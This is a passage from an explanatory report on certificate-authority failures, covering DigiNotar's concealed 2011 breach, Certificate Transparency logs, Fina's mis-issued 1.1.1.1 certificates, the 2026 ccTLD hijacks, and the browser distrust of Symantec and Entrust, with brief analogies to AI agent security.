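Aqua published safe versions and initial guidance on 20 March, the day after the attack. It responded much faster than DigiNotar, the certificate authority that kept quiet about its own break-in, but did not publish its full technical account until 1 April. The blogger Stéphane Robert criticised the delay and noted that outside researchers had already published many of the details.

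The attackers may also have slowed the warnings. Someone deleted the GitHub discussion where users were sharing evidence of the new attack. When a user opened another, at least 17 accounts posted generic praise within one second, burying the useful comments.

Aqua Security says it has no indication that the attack affected its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems and updates only after a security review. Robert objected that Aqua had published no outside audit to support this and had not said how many credentials it missed in March. In the Trivy team's closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised for failing to protect the software adequately and for the team's response. By then, the team had reset all its credentials and outside auditors had reviewed its security.

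Most of the recovery work fell to users. Aqua told them to install a safe version, replace every credential that an affected pipeline could reach, and check developers' computers for a program that the malware may have left to download more code. Replacing a credential stops a thief from using it again, but does not recover data already copied. Aqua could not contact every user, so some may never have learned that they needed to replace their credentials. The clean-up also removed old version tags, which could break pipelines that relied on them, even for users who had escaped the theft.

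## DigiNotar: a certificate authority that was hacked and said nothing

Unlike Aqua Security, which warned Trivy's users within a day, the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar kept quiet when it discovered in July 2011 that an intruder had issued false certificates in its name. The break-in became public 41 days later because Google's Chrome browser could check Google's certificates without relying on DigiNotar.

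DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures, and for Dutch public services under a state scheme called PKIoverheid. The security company VASCO bought it in early 2011.

### From break-in to bankruptcy

The dates below come from the final report of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, *Black Tulip*, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012).

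| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder gets in through two web servers running outdated software |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate-issuing servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificates, including the Google certificate later used in Iran |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts to revoke them |
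| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Google traffic begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts Chrome's warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate, and browser makers publish warnings |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust and takes over DigiNotar's certificate operations; most remaining browser makers withdraw theirs |
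| 5 September | DigiNotar reports the break-in to the police |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar found the false certificates through a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had been out of order and detected them on the day it started working again. By 27 July DigiNotar had revoked 332 certificates. It also called in the outside security firm that regularly tested its defences. That firm found that the intruder had controlled two of the certificate servers, but Fox-IT later found that it was all eight. On 28 July DigiNotar learned that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate, but at the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the problem.

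DigiNotar was contractually required to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran PKIoverheid. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, concludes that DigiNotar concealed the break-in and that the problem therefore came to light much too late. The cabinet also blamed the company for its silence, according to the trade publication Computable (2011).

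DigiNotar's silence mattered because the company could revoke only the certificates it could identify, and the Google certificate was not among them. Browser makers could have blocked everything DigiNotar had signed without a list, but only if they knew about the breach. The mass interception began 16 days after DigiNotar discovered it. When Google heard of the false certificate, it announced the same day that Chrome would stop accepting DigiNotar's certificates. A prompt report in July could therefore have prevented most of the harm. But DigiNotar could also have lost its place in the root stores, and with it much of its business, so it had a strong reason to hope that the problem was over.

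### How the interception worked

To read someone's Gmail, the attacker had to divert the connection and then present a certificate that the browser would accept. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely diverted connections through DNS cache poisoning. A DNS server looks up the internet address for a name such as google.com and stores the answers it gets from other servers. An attacker can flood it with forged answers until it stores a false one. Users of that server who try to reach Google then connect to the attacker's machine instead.

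The false certificate passed the browser's usual check because DigiNotar was in its root store. Many browsers also checked whether the certificate was still valid by querying DigiNotar's own status service, which meant relying on the hacked company to confirm its own certificate. The service returned "good" 654,313 times. DigiNotar had no record of the certificate, but "good" was the standard response for any certificate that nobody had revoked. These queries could have alerted DigiNotar, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that CAs watch for queries about certificates they have no record of.

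Accounts of the case usually give 531 false certificates and about 300,000 victims, nearly all in Iran. Fox-IT's report supports these figures with some qualifications. The 531 are only the certificates investigators could identify. The second figure comes from 298,140 internet addresses that sent requests to check the Google certificate. This is a rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. It also leaves out users of old browsers that didn't send these requests. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Most of the other addresses investigators sampled belonged to services that hide a user's location, so some of those users were probably in Iran too.

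The investigators traced the intruder to Iran, partly because the intruder once forgot to disguise the connection. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker who claimed responsibility called the attack revenge on the Dutch government for the Srebrenica massacre. The use of the certificates fits better with Fox-IT's conclusion that the aim was to spy on people in Iran.

### How Chrome exposed the false certificate

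After the usual check, Chrome also compared the keys for Google's own sites with a built-in list of valid keys. This technique, called key pinning, resembles the pinning that protected many pipelines from the altered Trivy add-ons. DigiNotar's key was not on the list, so Chrome blocked the page even though DigiNotar was still in its root store. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) confirms that this protected Chrome's users.

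After the Gmail user posted the warning, others reported the same problem. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. None of the bodies that supervised DigiNotar had discovered the break-in. A relying party exposed it, because Chrome could check DigiNotar's verdict against information of its own.

Google was unusually well placed to do this because it made the browser and ran the websites. Its list did not help people who used other browsers, and because it covered only Google's keys, it could not expose the false certificates for Skype, Facebook or the privacy network Tor. Even for Google's sites, 24 days passed between the start of the mass interception and the forum post. Browser makers later adopted a broader remedy, public logs in which any website's owner can look for false certificates.

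The operator of an AI agent could use pinning on a small scale by storing the expected keys of the few services to which the agent sends money or private data. The operator would have to update the list whenever a service changed its key, because the agent would otherwise treat that service as an impostor.

### Why nobody could list all the false certificates

A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number, so DigiNotar needed a complete list of serial numbers to undo the damage. It could not produce one, because its logs left out serial numbers and were kept on servers where the intruder had administrator rights. Someone had deleted database records, and the logs on two servers had gaps, one of six and a half hours and the other of about eight. A suspicious entry could still point to a false certificate, but a log without suspicious entries did not rule out false certificates.

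Investigators recognised the 531 false certificates by their conspicuous names, which included several other certificate authorities, the CIA and Mossad. A false certificate for an ordinary Dutch company would not have stood out. They obtained copies of only 333 of the 531 and found another 236 serial numbers that they could not match to any certificate. They found the serial number of the Google certificate used in Iran only in a deleted file they recovered. The intruder might also have issued false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones.

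DigiNotar therefore could not solve the problem by revoking certificates one at a time. From 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, its status service reported any certificate missing from its records as revoked. This protected only people whose software checked the service. To protect everyone else, browser makers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend keeping logs on a separate machine, behind a gateway that lets data through in only one direction, so that an intruder on the main servers cannot alter them.

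### The audits that DigiNotar had passed

One of DigiNotar's audit reports, *Independent Auditors' Report* (De Bruijn, 2008), is in Mozilla's file on the company's application to join the root store. The report gives the opinion of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) on DigiNotar's "extended validation" certificates, which require a stricter identity check. PwC tested a selection of transactions and controls from an 18-month period, then judged whether management's description of those controls was fair. The one exception it noted was that the certificates lacked a field for the customer's type of business. It also warned that fraud could go undetected and that its conclusions might not hold in future.

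Dutch rules had an accredited auditor examine each CA fully every three years and partly every year. Dirkx notes that these visits were always announced, and that the government relied on the auditor's judgement without considering how closely the auditor had examined the technology. DigiNotar's last audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in. OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, usually asked for the report around August and had not yet asked for this one. OPTA also supervised only certificates for electronic signatures, not those for websites.

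Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, by Prins (2011), describes serious weaknesses. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers that investigators examined had no antivirus protection. All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers under common administration, so a single username and a weak password gave access to all of them. The security company F-Secure also found pages on DigiNotar's website that hackers had defaced in May 2009 and that were still online when the breach became public.

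The physical security was much better. Staff needed a hand scan and a PIN to enter the server room, and a special hardware device protected the signing keys. But an intruder could reach the servers over the network, and DigiNotar left some keys active so that the servers could automatically sign lists of revoked certificates. This let the intruder sign false certificates without stealing a key. Fox-IT could rule out misuse only for the card payment keys, because the smartcard that activated them had reportedly stayed in a vault.

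When OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration, the receiver handling the bankruptcy objected that auditors had never criticised the single domain or the lack of a central log. OPTA replied in *Beslissing op bezwaar beëindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that a security measure is not adequate merely because an auditor has not objected to it, and that it would have found the security of DigiNotar's systems inadequate even without a break-in. This is a fair answer to DigiNotar, but it is also a criticism of the audits. If the receiver was right, the auditors either had not examined the network closely or had seen nothing wrong with it. Auditors of another CA, eMudhra, missed keys that anyone could guess.

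### Why the Dutch government could not simply drop DigiNotar

Dutch public services used DigiNotar's PKIoverheid certificates for citizens' logins, vehicle registration and property records. These certificates depended on the Dutch state's root key, so they would still work if browser makers rejected DigiNotar's own root. In the week after the exposure, the government told its users that, as far as anyone knew, the intruder had not reached the PKIoverheid systems. On 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out that the intruder had reached them.

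The government then had to either keep relying on certificates that might be false or risk disrupting public services. It could not easily judge the consequences because it had no list of which agencies used the certificates or for what. According to *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (Sterling, 2011), officials said they could not guarantee the security of the government's websites but did not tell people to avoid them.

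The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar but made the transition gradual. It took over DigiNotar's certificate systems that night, after talks with VASCO, and the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that this would allow an orderly move to other suppliers. The government also persuaded Microsoft to delay a planned update in the Netherlands by a week. The delay gave agencies time to replace their certificates but left Dutch users exposed to false ones for longer.

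The ministry had wanted a gradual migration, but OPTA gave DigiNotar only about 24 hours' notice before ending its registration on 14 September, which obliged the company to revoke all its certificates for legally binding signatures. Organisations of notaries and bailiffs asked a court to let their members keep the old certificates until they had new ones, but they lost the case. The tax administration kept some of its DigiNotar certificates even after most of the others had gone in November, because it considered the risk minimal.

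The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how public bodies managed such risks. According to Computable, the June 2012 report found that their leaders were much too remote from digital security and did not discuss it. A company whose agents all depend on one identity or screening service could be in the same position. It would need to know in advance which tasks would stop without that service and have a replacement ready.

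### Who bore the cost

The people in Iran whose traffic the attacker intercepted suffered the most serious harm, though they had never chosen DigiNotar and most had probably never heard of it. The attacker could read their email and steal the login cookies that kept them signed in. With those cookies, the attacker could return to their mailboxes later, open their stored documents and location data, and reset their passwords for other services. Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords.

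The Dutch state had to replace its certificates, run another company's systems during a crisis, and defend OPTA's decision in court, in some cases against other public bodies. Dirkx judged that the government responded quickly and adequately but criticised it for not analysing the risks beforehand. The praise calls for some caution because it came from the government's own audit service.

VASCO lost a company it had owned for less than a year. HKCERT's *DigiNotar CA security breach resulting in issuance of fake certificates* reports that VASCO said its own systems were completely separate from DigiNotar's. Computable reported that VASCO also commissioned another investigation and would use the results to help decide whether to seek compensation from DigiNotar's former major shareholders.

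OPTA's decision applied to DigiNotar and did not penalize PwC. PwC had addressed its 2008 report to DigiNotar's management and declined to say whether DigiNotar's services suited any customer's purpose. A Gmail user in Iran seeking compensation from PwC would first have had to show that PwC owed a legal duty to someone with whom it had no relationship.

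## Certificate Transparency: public logs of certificates

After DigiNotar's break-in, nobody could produce a complete list of the false certificates, and most of the impersonated companies had no way to look for them. Certificate Transparency (CT) addresses both problems with public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. A website's owner, or anyone else, can search these logs for false certificates.

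*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie et al., 2013), which engineers usually call RFC 6962, set out the design. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), or RFC 9162, formally replaced it, although the logs that browsers use still largely follow the 2013 version. Both versions share the same basic arrangement.

### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose the airline in the travel example orders a new certificate. The CA first checks that the airline controls its domain. It then prepares a precertificate, which contains everything in the final certificate except the evidence of logging, and sends it to several logs. Google, DigiCert, Cloudflare and other companies run these logs.

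Each log replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours at most. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the airline. A browser that enforces CT then checks the SCTs as well as the CA's signature. It already has the logs' public keys, so it can check the SCTs without contacting the logs or slowing the connection. Many browsers require SCTs from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

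CAs have a reason to take part because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. According to the abstract of RFC 9162, the aim is for software to eventually reject such certificates, "effectively forcing CAs" to log everything they issue. An intruder who took over a CA today could still sign a false certificate for Gmail, but would have to publish it in a log or find victims whose software doesn't check for logging.

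Browsers adopted the requirement over several years. Chrome applied it to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple, which makes Safari, to those issued after 15 October 2018. APNIC's *Web PKI* (2024) lists only Chrome and Safari as major browsers that required logging. Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025. The first two requirements were enough in practice, because few website owners would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects.

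The last part of the system is the monitor, a program that downloads new log entries and searches them for names its users care about. Anyone may run one, but the logs have become very large. Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate sells monitoring, writes in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* that SSLMate's copy of all the logs fills a 51-terabyte database.

### How a log proves that it contains a certificate

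CT logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that makes deletions detectable. In an ordinary database, an operator could delete an entry unnoticed. The logs use the hash function SHA-256, which ClawHub also used to fingerprint skills. It turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same result.

A log might hold eight certificates, numbered 1 to 8. It hashes each certificate, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left.

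| Level | Hashes | Input to each hash |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | One certificate |
| Second | H12, H34, H56, H78 | Two neighbouring hashes from the bottom level |
| Third | H1234, H5678 | Two neighbouring hashes from the second level |
| Top | Root | H1234 and H5678 |

The log's operator signs the root. If the operator later altered one character of certificate 3, H3 would change, and so would H34, H1234 and the root.

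Now suppose that the airline's certificate is number 3. Someone who has the certificate and the signed root wants proof that the certificate is in the log. The log needs to send only three hashes, H4, H12 and H5678, and the person checking does the rest:

1. Hash the certificate to get H3.
2. Join H3 with H4 and hash them to get H34.
3. Join H12 with H34 and hash them to get H1234.
4. Join H1234 with H5678 and hash them to get the root.

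If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. An early draft of the standard, Laurie and colleagues' *Certificate Transparency* (2012), calls these three hashes an "audit path". The person checking does not need to see the other seven certificates. To make a missing certificate pass this check, the operator would have to find hashes that produce the same root, which is not feasible with SHA-256.

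Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof that a certificate is in the log. For a tree with 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion), the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The number of entries is rarely an exact power of two, so the draft splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length. For example, it splits six entries into a group of four and a group of two.

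### Consistency proofs and dishonest logs

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate was in the log at one moment. To show that nobody has rewritten the log since then, the operator supplies a consistency proof, which links an old root to a newer one.

Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six certificates, and the log has since grown to eight. The old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log sends H1234, H56 and H78. The monitor hashes the first two together and confirms that the result matches the root it saved. It then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678 to get the new root. Both roots contain the same H1234 and H56, so the first six certificates are unchanged. If the operator had since removed certificate 3, no three hashes would produce both roots.

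The simplest of a dishonest operator's other options is to sign a promise to log a false certificate and never add it. The browser would accept the certificate because it sees only the promise. Laurie and colleagues' remedy is to let anyone who has seen the promise later demand proof that the certificate was logged. If the operator cannot provide it, the signed promise is evidence of misconduct. This works only if someone requests the proof, and browsers seldom do, partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which website the user visited.

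The operator could also keep two versions of the log, one with the false certificate for the victim and one without it for the monitors. Each version would pass its own inclusion and consistency proofs. To detect the deception, people who have seen different versions must compare their signed roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries would show that the operator kept two versions, since it signed both. Engineers have proposed ways for browsers and monitors to exchange roots, but browsers do not routinely do so.

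Requiring two logs makes both tricks harder, because an attacker would need the help, or the stolen keys, of a CA and at least two logs. CT still relies on outside parties, but hiding a certificate now requires several of them to fail together, whereas in 2011 the failure of DigiNotar alone was enough.

### Twelve false certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Devices need a DNS service to look up names, so they connect to this one by number, and its certificate has to contain that number. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that is also a CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Someone who held one of them and could intercept connections to the service could have sent its users to fake websites.

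Fina said it had been testing its systems and someone had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates support this explanation, since they name an invented company, "TEST D.D.", and include names such as "ssltest5", which could not belong to a real website. Fina also said the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

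All twelve certificates were in the public logs, and anyone who opened one of the certificates could have seen that something was wrong. According to Cloudflare's timeline, Fina itself had revoked nine of them before the case became public, five within 33 minutes of issue, and then issued more. The first public complaint came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

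| Time (UTC), September 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st, 05:23 | Someone posts about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News |
| 2nd, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its vulnerability programme and misjudges it |
| 3rd, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report and misjudges that too |
| 3rd, 10:59 | Cloudflare's staff notice a report on a public mailing list |
| 3rd, 12:23 | Cloudflare has an initial list of nine certificates |
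| 3rd, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4th, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last of the twelve |

Cloudflare was about as well equipped to notice as any company could be, since it operates CT logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about suspicious certificates. It admitted to three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to an IP address. Cloudflare had also not built adequate filters for the alerts it could receive, and it had too many certificates for staff to review by hand. Because so many of the alerts were irrelevant, it had not switched them on for all its domains. Users of ClawHub face a similar problem when most of a scanner's warnings are false.

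The logs were very useful once people started looking. Cloudflare had its first list of certificates less than an hour and a half after its staff noticed the mailing-list report, and it could check every other logged certificate for its names. Outsiders also investigated Fina's other certificates. In the discussion of Zhang's *Incident Report: Mis-issued Certificates for SAN iPAddress:1.1.1.1* (2025), participants pointed to a suspicious certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and found certificates for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. A Mozilla representative replied that Firefox had never trusted Fina but still encouraged Fina to file an incident report.

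Chrome, Android and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default either. Microsoft's root store did, so the certificates mainly endangered software that relied on it. Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one" because most DNS software does not require proof of logging. If Fina had issued the same certificates without logging them, DNS software that trusted Fina would still have accepted them, and Cloudflare might never have found out.

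### False certificates from hijacked country domains

Fina skipped a check that CAs are supposed to make. In September 2026, attackers obtained false certificates from CAs that had apparently done this check correctly.

Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (6 October 2026) reports that attackers had compromised the infrastructure behind three country-code domains: .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). The registry of such a domain keeps the central directory that the rest of the internet uses to find the DNS servers for each name under it. By changing DNS records, the attackers could answer for google.com.gh as if they owned it.

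A CA usually checks that an applicant controls a domain by asking them to place a random code in the domain's DNS records or on its website. As Arntz (2026) explains in *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services*, whoever controls the DNS can pass this test. Google had "no reason to believe" that the CAs had done anything wrong. Their verdicts were true in a narrow sense, since the attackers did control those domains when the CAs checked, but the CAs could not see that the attackers had no right to control them.

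The logs make it possible to reconstruct what happened to Google's own names. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* lists certificates from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues them free of charge:

| Domains | Issued | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| google.com.gh, youtube.com.gh | 22 September | 26 September |
| google.sl, google.com.sl, youtube.sl | 25 September | 1 October |
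| google.as, youtube.as | 27 September | 1 October |

These certificates remained valid for four to six days. Another CA service, ZeroSSL, also issued a certificate for google.com.sl and revoked it on 26 September. Somebody had clearly noticed the problem by then, yet the attackers obtained certificates for the .as names a day later.

Google says it learned of the hijacks in the week before its post, but it is unclear what first alerted it. Google blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome and worked with the CAs to revoke them for users of other software. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*, Google then used the logs to find more victims, including several leading global brands. It blocked those certificates too and contacted the owners where it could.

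The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports 12 unauthorised certificates for Google and YouTube domains. iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's public blocklist and found 32 in total, including those for other organisations. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that nobody has independently reproduced this count, and that the attackers obtained most of the certificates in each hijack within about 90 minutes. A monitor that checked the logs once a day could have missed the operation until it was over.

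The total may be higher than 32, as Google said, "we cannot guarantee that our analysis identified every affected domain". A log entry doesn't show whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate. The false certificates came from reputable CAs and contained no obvious sign, like "TEST D.D.", that they were false. Google could recognise the ones for its own domains because it knew what it had ordered. For other domains, it had to infer which certificates were false from the timing and the names.

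### Why stricter checks would not have stopped the hijackers

Since March 2025, CAs have had to repeat each check from several places on the internet. Google describes this as an effective countermeasure against attackers who divert traffic on its way to the real website. It does little against a hijacked registry, because every location then receives the same false answer from the official source.

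Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* reports that, since March 2026, another new rule has required CAs to use DNSSEC, a system of signatures on DNS answers, when they validate a domain. This should stop many forgeries. But the registry publishes the information CAs need to check the signatures of the domains below it, so an attacker who controls the registry may be able to remove or replace that information.

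A site's owner can name the CAs allowed to issue its certificates in a record, but this record has a similar weakness because it is also part of the DNS. Mascellino reports Google's view that the record cannot stop an attacker during a hijack but can help afterwards. CAs may reuse a successful check for some time, so an attacker could request more certificates even after the owner had regained the domain. The owner can prevent this by restoring a strict record that also names the customer account allowed to order certificates. Some CAs already support this extension, and Feisty Duck reports that it will become mandatory.

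The weakness dates back to at least 2017. In November of that year, *.tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt* (Cater, 2017) reported that Firefox's blocklist had gained many certificates for names under Togo's domain, including google.tg. Let's Encrypt had issued them three days earlier, and a comment on the change to the list gave the reason as "registry problems". Nearly nine years later, attackers who controlled a small registry could still obtain valid certificates for Google.

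### Who has to watch the logs

CT detects false certificates only after a CA has issued them. By then an attacker may already be using one, and the certificate can take up to a day to appear in a log. CT may also deter some attackers, who have a reason not to request a certificate if they know it will become public, though nobody can count the attacks prevented this way. Discovering a false certificate does let other people act. In an early draft of the second version, Laurie and colleagues expected that owners who found one would be able to work with browser makers to have the CA removed from browsers' root stores. Browser makers have since used logged evidence against several CAs.

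CT only helps if someone monitors the logs. APNIC calls it "somewhat effective" but found that domain owners often do not use the protections available to them. After the hijacks, Google advised companies to monitor all their domains continuously, including regional ones they own but do not use. A company with hundreds of domains then needs an up-to-date list of the certificates it has ordered, so that whoever receives an alert can tell whether the certificate is genuine.

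Few owners will maintain their own copy of a 51-terabyte archive, so most have to rely on a monitoring service. That service is another outside verifier, and owners rely on it even when it sends no alerts. Someone who had relied on Cloudflare's monitor to catch certificates with numeric addresses would have taken no alerts to mean that there was nothing to find. A public log of safety verdicts on agents, if anyone built one, would have the same problem. A free search tool such as crt.sh, which Sectigo runs, provides a second check, but the owner has to remember to use it.

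Even prompt monitoring doesn't protect people already connecting to a fake website. They depend on the browser maker to block the certificate or the CA to revoke it, and Google warns that Chrome's blocks do not reliably protect users of other software.

Much software outside browsers does not check whether certificates are logged, including some of the networking code that agents use. Adding the check is complicated because logs open and close, and the software needs a current list of them. Google's *Certificate Transparency* documentation describes "frozen" lists, which Google offers to keep applications working if they enforce CT with an old copy of its list. The frozen lists include two imitation logs whose private keys are public. Anyone can use those keys to sign a promise to log any certificate, so an application with a frozen list will accept a false certificate that appears in no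 log.

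## How browsers punish certificate authorities: Symantec and Entrust

Public logs can expose a false certificate, and browser makers can then punish the CA that issued it by removing the CA from their root stores or refusing its new certificates. This decision is known as distrust. Browser makers distrusted DigiNotar within days of its exposure, after a break-in. They later distrusted Symantec and Entrust for careless work and broken promises.

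### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

The CA/Browser Forum, which sets the common rules, describes itself as a "voluntary gathering". Its Baseline Requirements cover how a CA must check an applicant, what a certificate must contain and how quickly the CA must revoke a faulty one. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each have a team, called a root program, that runs a root store and adds its own rules. These teams, not the Forum, have the power to remove a CA from a browser.

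The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026) record that CAs complained these separate demands are becoming burdensome. Apple's representative replied that the programs coordinate where they can but keep independent goals. Google consults CAs before changing its policy, and it answered about 80 questions on the latest version. The CAs then had 22 days to review the final text and formally acknowledge it.

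The root programs get much of their evidence from annual audits, which follow either the WebTrust criteria or European standards. Outsiders often cannot tell how auditors choose the samples they examine. The programs had planned to make auditors disclose their sampling methods from January 2027. At the March meeting, an auditor from the accounting firm BDO objected that CAs' records were too varied for such a requirement, and the programs agreed to drop it until they could define it better.

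A CA that breaks a rule also has to publish an incident report explaining the cause and the remedy, usually on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can question it. A Mozilla update published by the CA/Browser Forum (2024) covered 136 open incidents between 1 January and 20 May 2024. Many involved late replies to complaints, outdated policy documents or wrongly formatted certificates.

### Symantec's test certificates

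Symantec sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. These certificates made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, according to a Google proposal that Markham (2017) reproduces in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*.

SecurityWeek reported that a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested appeared in the public logs in 2015. Symantec's staff had created it to test their systems. The company investigated and reported 23 such certificates, covering five organisations. Sleevi (2015) says in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found more in a few minutes using only the logs. After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

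Sleevi, an engineer on Chrome, was concerned that Symantec could not determine the extent of the problem even after an audit. DigiNotar had been unable to list its false certificates because an intruder had tampered with its records, but Symantec had no such excuse. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, almost two years before Chrome required this of all CAs.

### 127 certificates or 30,000

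On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer of SSLMate published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates he had found in the logs. They came from several CAs and contained words such as "test" or "example". Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a South Korean partner. CrossCert was one of four companies allowed to check applicants and issue certificates under Symantec's name.

According to Symantec's account in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), the company's software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers overrode the warnings. Symantec revoked the 31 still-valid certificates the next day and later closed the partner programme.

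Symantec had supervised its partners mainly by reading their audit reports, so it too was relying on outside auditors. CrossCert's latest audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, and all 127 certificates dated from well before or just after that period. Symantec also learned that CrossCert had the audit cover fewer issuing CAs to save money, and that the auditors' report did not mention this. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* notes that the audit of another partner, Certsuperior, did report poorly trained staff issuing certificates and an insecure network.

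In March 2017 Google announced that the number of Symantec certificates issued in violation of the rules had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading", according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017), and complained that Google had singled it out although other certificate authorities were involved.

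In its list, Mozilla gives 127 confirmed cases, then says that Symantec promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and review more than 20,000 from the other partners. Google's larger figure of 30,000 appears to be the sum of those two groups. Nobody had shown that all 30,000 were wrong, so Symantec had a point. But a browser has to decide whether it can rely on a certificate, and here the only evidence was often the partners' own records, which Mozilla considered suspect.

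### Removing Symantec without breaking the web

If Chrome had rejected all of Symantec's certificates at once, its users would have seen warnings on a large part of the web. Google worried that users would learn to ignore warnings and would blame the browser. Some websites also needed Symantec because old devices recognised few other CAs.

Google first proposed reducing the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates that Chrome accepted, from 33 months to nine, over several releases. After months of discussion with Mozilla, Symantec and the public, it chose a simpler plan based on when Symantec had issued each certificate. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* and Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the stages:

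| When Symantec's old systems issued the certificate | When Chrome stopped accepting it |
|---|---|
| Before 1 June 2016 | Version 66, about 17 April 2018 |
| 1 June 2016 to 1 December 2017 | Version 70, from about 23 October 2018 |
| After 1 December 2017 | Version 65, early 2018 |

Google stopped trusting the oldest certificates before the middle group because the oldest ones predated the logging requirement, so outsiders were less likely to spot a false one. Google phased in the final step over several weeks so that the remaining websites could notice the problem and get a new certificate.

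Google originally wanted to reject the oldest certificates in August 2017, and Markham, who worked on Mozilla's root program, proposed December. Google chose April 2018 partly because many companies freeze changes to their systems around the end of the year. Users therefore had to rely on the doubtful certificates for eight months longer than Google first intended, though Google reserved the right to act sooner if it learned of new risks.

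Under the plan, another CA would issue certificates for Symantec's customers while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Symantec chose DigiCert for this, then decided to sell DigiCert the whole business. Symantec (2017) announced a price of about $950 million in cash and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares. Fortune's *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017) described the sale as a way out of the feud with Google. Symantec lost its role as a CA because browsers distrusted it, but its owners did far better than DigiNotar's.

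### Entrust's missing links

Entrust's largest incident began when it issued about 26,668 extended validation certificates without a required web link to its policy document, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). Entrust made this small mistake because it had misread how two sets of rules fit together.

The rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Entrust instead decided to keep issuing them and not to revoke the existing ones. It argued that the missing link did not affect security and that mass revocation would harm its customers, and it proposed changing the rule. It reversed its decision after strong public criticism, but by 1 May 2024 it had revoked only 55% of the certificates. In a related case involving 1,176 certificates, it had revoked 26%.

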